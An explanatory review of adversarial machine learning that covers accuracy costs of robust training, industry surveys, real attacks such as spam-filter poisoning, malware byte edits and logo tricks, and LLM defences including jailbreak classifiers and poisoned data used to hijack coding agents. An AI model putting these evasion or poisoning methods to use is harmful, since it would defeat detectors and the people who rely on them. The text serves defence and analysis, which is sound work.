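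Prach and Lampert prove that the difference can be far larger. Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, each with 22 features that are either $+1$ or $-1$. An arbitrary table assigns a label to each of the about 4.2 million possible combinations of these features. Each example also has a 23rd feature, a tiny number whose sign equals the label.

An ordinary classifier is always right because it can read the sign of the tiny number. An attacker can set that number to zero, so a robust classifier has to use the table instead. The 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of the table's rows, and the classifier has to guess the rest because the table follows no pattern. Averaged over all possible tables, its robust accuracy can't exceed about 51%. Someone who knew the table could build a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, so the problem doesn't force a trade-off, but 50,000 examples are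 too few to learn the table. Each extra feature in the table doubles the amount of data needed.

Real pictures follow patterns, so they can't be as hard to learn as an arbitrary table. But Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same problem in CIFAR-10. They split the pictures into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the pictures vary in each one, and trained ordinary networks on some of the components.

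| Components kept | Share of the variation | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The first 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All except the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| The last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

Components so faint that an attacker can easily overwrite them also contain most of the information about what a picture shows. The first 16 components are much harder to overwrite, but networks trained on them mostly memorised the training pictures. With the first 16 components and the faint ones after the 512th, ordinary training still reached 86% accuracy, but robust accuracy was only 35%.

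Some of the extra training data that robust models need may be unlabelled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) divide robust error into two parts. One depends on whether the model gives the right answer, and the other on whether it gives the same answer after the input is altered. Only the first part requires labels. A training method based on this idea improved robustness on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

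Aditi Raghunathan and co-workers take a similar view. They constructed a problem in which adversarial training makes a model's predictions worse, and they suggest using an ordinary model to label extra training data for the robust one. Yang and colleagues tested a version of this method that used only the original labelled data. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it was up to 1.6 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training, but under attack it was two to four points less accurate. Their test is weak evidence of how well the method works with the extra data it was designed for.

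Other results suggest that more data may not close the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits. Both kinds of model improved as the training set grew, but ordinary models improved faster and overtook the robust ones. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap.

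### What it costs to narrow the gap

Some improvements are easy to make, such as adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. In tests by Yang and colleagues on house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54% to 62%. An ordinary model with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, leaving a gap of under three points. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by at most two points, and the gap stayed above seven.

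A larger network can also reduce the loss of clean accuracy. When TRADES put the heaviest weight on robustness, a small network lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy on handwritten digits and a larger one lost none.

Extra data helps more reliably, but the amount needed grows quickly. Prach and Lampert trained networks whose output can never change by more than the input does. If the top class's score is far enough ahead of the others, no small alteration can change the answer. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five percentage points to the share of pictures with a correct and guaranteed answer. The guarantee covered $\ell_2$ alterations of size up to 36/255, enough to change one colour value in one pixel by 36 steps out of 255.

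The best network for robustness reached 61.7% on this measure. At five points per doubling of the training set, getting above 90% would take six doublings, or 3.2 million pictures instead of 50,000. This estimate is optimistic, because the gains shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. The same network design reached 93.2% clean accuracy when trained for accuracy alone, so its structure didn't cause the lower score.

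Some of the training pictures can be artificial. Several groups have trained robust models on artificial pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, and Prach and Lampert found that the trend continued with such pictures. They kept total computing fixed when they varied the amount of data. Increasing computing alone produced smaller gains than adding data, and those gains soon levelled off.

In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and co-workers studied how robustness to $\ell_\infty$ alterations grows with scale. According to Prach and Lampert, they concluded that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with current techniques would take much more computing than training recent large language models. This is discouraging for tasks harder than CIFAR-10, but the estimate is based on the techniques of 2024, and a method that learns more from each image would change it.

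With large pretrained models, a developer could do the adversarial training once, and users could then adapt the model to their own tasks without repeating it. The experiments in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* still used adversarial training for every new task, but Kumano's theorem shows that skipping it is possible in principle. Users would need more examples, though. One example can be enough to bring ordinary classification within a fixed gap of the best possible accuracy, while the number needed for robust classification grows with the square root of the number of features. Every user would also inherit the loss of clean accuracy from the original training. Kumano notes that nobody knows how well this approach would work at the scale of today's largest models.

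### A robot that followed people

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested how a loss of accuracy affects a working machine. They built a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about one metre. One network detected hand gestures in camera images to switch the robot on or off. Another took 541 distances from a laser scanner as input and output one of seven commands, such as "forward" or "stay".

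They trained the gesture network to resist changes of zero, one or two steps out of 255 in each colour value. They then ran the robot through seven scenarios, including direct sunlight and an operator in a surgical mask, and counted how often it wrongly switched on or off.

| Alteration in training | Clean accuracy | Gestures misread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 step | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 steps | 71.9% | 18 |

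Losing nearly six points of accuracy didn't affect the robot's behaviour, but losing 26 points made it unreliable. That was a large loss for a modest level of protection, since people can't see a change of two steps. The set-up probably caused part of the loss. There were only 1,825 training pictures, and the researchers adjusted only the last few layers of a network pretrained in the ordinary way, so most of it couldn't adapt to the attacks.

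The scanner network had to satisfy a safety rule rather than resist small alterations. It must never output a forward command when something is less than 20 centimetres ahead, whatever the other readings are. Training included a proof that the network satisfied the rule. Lechner and colleagues tried three versions of the rule, each stricter than the last. The mildest applied only if at least three neighbouring laser beams detected the object, while the other two required just one.

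| Safety rule | Clean accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Mild | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Stricter | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Strictest | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Without the rule, the robot handled boxes, a table and a narrow hallway, but the researchers found a set of readings that made the network output "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres away. The rule made this impossible, but the robot could no longer get around the boxes or through the hallway. Under the two milder versions of the rule, the robot failed only while moving forward, where the rule applied. An eight-point loss spread evenly over all seven commands might have done less harm.

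The study used one robot, small training sets and methods from 2021, so its exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. A developer could also enforce this particular rule without reducing the network's accuracy, by adding a few lines of ordinary code that stop the motors when the scanner detects something too close. That wouldn't work for the gesture network, because nobody can write a simple rule for recognising an altered picture.

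## Whether these limits explain which defences are deployed

Few organisations appear to use the defences described so far. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, asked 28 organisations whether they secured their machine-learning systems against attacks of this kind. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said no. The requirements and costs of the defences offer an obvious explanation, which amounts to the following argument:

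1. Organisations face adversarial examples, poisoning or backdoors.
2. They know about the defences.
3. The defences require knowledge or clean data that the organisations lack, or cost more than they save.
4. Therefore the organisations don't deploy them.

Defences may go undeployed for reasons other than these limits. For example, a company that has never heard of adversarial training isn't avoiding it because of the lost accuracy.

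### Attacks that have happened

Some of the clearest cases involve systems that learn from the public. In 2016, Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to post racist messages. Spammers' attacks on Gmail's spam filter were more organised. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in *Attacks Against Machine Learning* (2018) that spammers made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail.

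*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) lists two more cases. In one, attackers poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, so that it classed harmless files as malware. In the other, attackers got past face recognition in financial systems to impersonate people. The best-known fraud of this type appears in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE. Two people in China defeated the face check of a local government's tax system and collected about $77 million through false invoices. They supplied a prepared video instead of the live camera picture, so a model trained to resist small alterations would probably not have stopped them.

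Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, don't count the attack on Tay as adversarial machine learning because people carried it out by hand, though it fits the usual definition of data poisoning. They are right in their main complaint that many supposedly real-world attacks are academic demonstrations, or attacks that nobody would have a reason to carry out. For example, one study copied a translation service by querying it, but only for one pair of languages. Such services support more than 100 languages, and copying every pair would mean repeating the attack over 5,000 times.

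Few incidents have been reported. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Kathrin Grosse and co-workers surveyed about 140 practitioners, of whom 24 had seen someone circumvent an AI system. Only three described an adversarial-example attack and two described poisoning. In one of the poisoning cases, workers hired to label training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would take their jobs.

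Low counts are weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a successful attack may leave no visible sign. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, none of whom monitored their models for such attacks. Grosse and colleagues later surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). They found that all six attacks they considered were possible in some real systems, but that researchers often assumed attackers had information that few real attackers would have.

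The first premise is true of spam filters, malware scanners, identity checks and public chatbots, because some of the people who use them want to defeat them. It is much less likely to be true of a model that forecasts a company's sales from its own accounts.

### Cropped logos and blurred names

Even where attacks are common, they may not be the ones the defences are meant to stop. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The system uses several image classifiers to compare logos, page layouts and login forms. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 to human analysts because their classification was uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these and stopped after finding 100 possible adversarial examples.

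The attackers used simple tricks. They changed the style of the company's name in 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo in 23, and cropped something in 20. Thirteen pages had no logo. Phishers have used some of these tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in pictures. The researchers couldn't prove how any particular page was made, but they thought it unlikely that the attackers had computed gradients.

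This sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so the analysts would not have seen an attack that made it accept a page with high confidence. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's products to find their weaknesses, came to a similar view in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Simple methods fooled many models that interpret images, and the most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts of a system. The team recommends testing simple techniques first because real attackers are more likely to try them.

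*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same reasoning to systems that detect network intruders. Outsiders normally can't see these systems' parameters or query them, and many properties of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't alter them freely. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks in this field require a lot of resources and bring little benefit. It promotes an alternative to those defences, and stressing the resources they require strengthens its case.

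These findings support part of the third premise. A cropped logo or a missing company name is a large alteration under all the usual norms, so adversarial training against faint noise offers no guarantee against it. A phishing-detection company might be right to decline adversarial training, because it is designed for a different kind of alteration.

Such a company would also find little research on its own problem. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these papers, 63% used images as test data, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Just 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems.

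### Tests of commercial products

Published attacks can work much less well on a complete product than on a model in a laboratory. Ningfei Wang and co-workers (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested such attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against one function of one system, but they didn't generalise, and overall success rates were far lower than expected. One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to fool the camera throughout the car's approach. This memory would be useful even without an attacker, for instance when a lorry briefly blocks the view, so the manufacturer may get some protection without adding a separate defence.

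Gmail's malware scanner was easier to fool. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), one model in the scanner identifies each file's type and sends the file to a specialised detector. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled that model about 90% of the time, so the file went to the wrong detector. The researchers used gradients to choose the changes, but they point out that an attacker could make random changes instead and keep the best ones.

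The same researchers developed a defence. Against it, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time, and Google deployed the defended model. This deployment is a clear exception to the argument's conclusion. Google knew about the attack, had researchers who could design a remedy, and runs a service through which people constantly try to send malware.

Antivirus companies have a harder problem because they sell their detectors to anyone, including attackers. Researchers who reverse-engineered the antivirus product Cylance found that it classified malware as harmless if the malware contained text associated with files the product treated as safe. Raff and colleagues generally advise against robust models, but they call robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in this case and report that it was part of the company's response.

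Poisoning is a growing concern for companies that build on other people's data and models. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report for Microsoft, describes how attackers can use poisoned datasets and model files to hijack AI agents that write software, for example to run commands on the victim's computer. In 2023, Raff and colleagues put the probability of poisoning close to zero, largely on their own judgement. That estimate looks too low now that agents can act on a model's output without a person checking it and researchers have shown that 250 documents are enough for a simple backdoor.

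### What practitioners know

The second premise is the weakest. Only five of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed said they had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said their company's main threats were targeted phishing and ordinary malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". The sample leaned towards security-sensitive fields such as banking and health care, so awareness elsewhere was probably lower.

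Many security analysts also assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already protected models against these attacks. Organisations that bought machine learning as a service expected the supplier to deal with the problem. When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would do the most harm, ten organisations chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples, although adversarial examples dominated research.

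These interviews are nearly seven years old, and awareness has surely grown since chatbots became common. But Mink and colleagues found much the same problems in 2023, when they interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through a website for freelancers. Only one had tested a model against adversarial attacks before releasing it. Only one had access to colleagues who specialised in machine learning security. The others mostly came across the subject by chance, for example in podcasts, and found research papers hard to understand or apply.

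Some who knew of the attacks misunderstood them. One interviewee believed that an attacker would first have to break into his company's computers, but a black-box attack doesn't require that, and the company let customers query its models over the internet. Another expected the ordinary security team to stop any attack before it reached the model, even though clients could send the model any input.

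The sample also included people who forecast sales or government finances, mostly from internal data. Their lack of defences doesn't show that the defences are too hard to deploy, because it isn't clear that anyone would attack their models.

Deployment depends on how a company is organised as well as on what its staff know. In many of the companies, one team collected the data, another trained the model, and neither knew what the other did. The security team often worked separately from both. Poisoning enters through the data, but its effects appear only in the finished model, so no team could see the whole attack. Several interviewees didn't know who was responsible for defending the model.

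The studies suggest several distinct reasons for not using a defence, and improving the defence would remove only some of them.

| Reason | Evidence | Would a cheaper, less demanding defence help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows about the attack | 5 of 28 organisations had working knowledge | Only if standard tools included it |
| Nobody is responsible | Data, model and security teams worked apart | Not by itself |
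| Nobody sees attacks | None of 21 practitioners monitored for them | No |
| Nobody rewards the work | Companies put other goals first | Partly, because it would take less time |
| No usable software exists | Practitioners found papers but few finished tools | Partly, if someone also built the software |
| The defence costs too much or needs unavailable data | Little direct testimony | Yes |

Practitioners rarely give the third premise, in the last row, as their reason. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) still treats the importance of time and money as a hypothesis to test. It also cites Franziska Boenisch and co-workers, who concluded from interviews with 72 people that practitioners put functionality ahead of security.

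The closest thing to direct testimony comes from Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. Apruzzese and colleagues quote him asking why the company should prioritise adversarial examples when many more common attacks already got past its detectors. Berlin also argued that computing an adversarial example isn't the expensive part of an attack, since criminals spend more on building tools that produce many varied attacks without an obvious signature. His argument is about where to spend a limited budget, so it would apply even to a defence that lost no accuracy.

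The limits of the defences may still affect deployment indirectly. If a defence worked well without clean data or tuning, and without reducing accuracy, the makers of PyTorch could switch it on by default, and it would protect companies that had never heard of the attack. No such defence exists, so each organisation has to choose, adapt and maintain its own. That takes awareness and staff that most of them lacked.

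### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff and colleagues offer a simple way to check the third premise directly. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$, and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on others. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

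$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) = c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is the harm the robust model prevents on attacks, and the right side is the harm its extra mistakes cause on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the equation reduces to $z = pA$. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate.

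The result changes greatly if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake. The table gives the largest acceptable loss of accuracy for the same model.

| Attacks per million inputs | Attack costs the same as a mistake | Attack costs 100 times as much | Attack costs 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.95 points | 48 points | 86 points |
| 100 | 0.01 points | 0.9 points | 8.6 points |
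| 1 | 0.0001 points | 0.01 points | 0.1 points |

Real defences do worse than the equation assumes, because they stop only some attacks. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model by about ten points and raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to 43.5%. If all mistakes were equally harmful, the training would be worthwhile only if attacks made up nearly a fifth or more of the model's inputs.

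The extra computation needed for training makes the comparison even less favourable. Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as usual, while *A Guide to Robust Generalization* estimates ten times as much. Even a tenfold increase may matter to a company that retrains its model every month.

They conclude that most companies shouldn't build robust models. This is convincing for a company that is rarely attacked and loses little each time, but not for every company that handles money. A bank can often recover a loan it granted by mistake to an honest customer, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. The share of attacks can also rise, because criminals who discover a trick that works will use it again. A bank that waits for attacks to become common may therefore suffer heavy losses before it responds.

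### Controlling access and watching for misuse

A company can often make attacks harder without changing the model. Raff and colleagues recommend requiring users to register with a credit card or a security key, adding rules written by people, and retraining models regularly so that attacks go out of date. They also suggest signing each training example together with its label to protect against poisoning. Like other provenance checks, this can't show that the example was harmless to begin with.

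They also recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand. If a company checks 3,000 and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about one in 1,000 inputs. To show that attacks make up less than one in 10,000, it would have to check about 30,000. This assumes that the checkers recognise attacks, but human inspectors missed most clean-label poisoning in the tests by Zeng and colleagues.

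Facebook's system for fighting spam, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as posting too quickly. Only the fourth examines the content with the kind of model that researchers usually attack. Someone who tries thousands of slightly different pictures may therefore lose their account before learning much about the image classifier. Blocked users usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and the system sometimes responds differently to the same input.

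None of this makes the model itself more robust, and a patient expert may need few attempts. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them while the pages still looked the same to a visitor. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector. The winners used only 320 queries, few enough to stay under many usage limits, but they relied on great expertise and finished on the last of the 42 days. A contestant working alone succeeded in 12 days with 608 queries.

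Access control is also impossible for some systems. Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, or buy an antivirus product and study it. An online loan service, by contrast, already has to check applicants' identities, and doing so may stop more fraud than a robust model would.

Ordinary software security also matters for downloaded models. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025) warns that several common model file formats allow an attacker to run code on the computer that opens the file. An attacker who can do this does not need to hide a backdoor in the model's parameters.

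### Defences that organisations use despite the cost

A loss of accuracy doesn't always prevent adoption. Differential privacy lowers accuracy, yet Raff and colleagues list the US Census Bureau, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft among its users. These organisations adopted it to protect personal data rather than to resist poisoning. They had a definite obligation to the people in the data and could use the method to prove they were meeting it.

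Developers of language models accept a different drawback when they use safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones. These classifiers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model ignore its safety training.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained such classifiers on artificial examples they generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The defender has to know the attacker's goal, such as getting help with chemical weapons, but not the wording of the attack. The developer can easily generate clean examples, though someone still has to make sure they resemble real requests.

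In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the system by 23.7%. An earlier version had refused too many harmless requests to be practical. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a newer version refused 0.05% of ordinary requests, with about 1% more computing.

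Developers accept these drawbacks because a single successful attack could do serious harm. Suppose that helping one person build a weapon is as bad as wrongly refusing 10,000 harmless requests, which surely understates the harm. Leaving aside the extra computing, the 2025 classifiers would be worthwhile if more than about one request in two million was such an attack. They would make little sense for a chatbot that recommends recipes, where a successful attack would do little harm.

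Anthropic was also well placed to reduce the classifiers' drawbacks because it ran the model itself. It could count refusals on real traffic, adjust the classifiers and update them for all its users at once. A hospital that downloads a finished image classifier has none of these advantages.

A developer can make false alarms less disruptive as well as less frequent. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Someone whose harmless request triggers such a safeguard still gets an answer, although it may be a worse one. This works because a weaker model can do less harm with a dangerous request. Switching to a weaker model wouldn't help with a road-sign reader, because a less accurate answer could itself cause an accident.

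### Choosing what to give up

In NIST's guidance, Vassilev and colleagues write that organisations may need to accept trade-offs between properties such as accuracy, robustness and fairness, and to choose which to prioritise based on the system and its use. Vassilev's slides state more firmly that organisations "need to accept trade-offs". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because robust training lost no accuracy on handwritten digits and some poor defences can be improved without a trade-off.

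The NIST report recommends comparing defences on several properties at once. Suppose one sign reader has 95% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy, a second has 90% and 60%, and a third has 88% and 55%. The second is better than the third on both measures, so the third can be ruled out. The choice between the first two depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm a mistake does, and the accuracy figures don't measure either.

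Vassilev and colleagues also advise against relying on tests alone. Testing can still be worthwhile if it closes enough easy routes that an attack is no longer worth the effort. But an organisation may need further measures where a failure would be serious. For example, designers of systems based on language models can assume that some malicious instructions will get through, and give the model that reads untrusted text fewer permissions than the model that takes actions.

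Regulation can lead engineers to use expensive methods. Vassilev and colleagues note that engineers in fields such as aviation and cryptography have long used formal verification, but that its very high cost has kept it from spreading widely. They say that those fields now use it mainly in applications where regulations require it.
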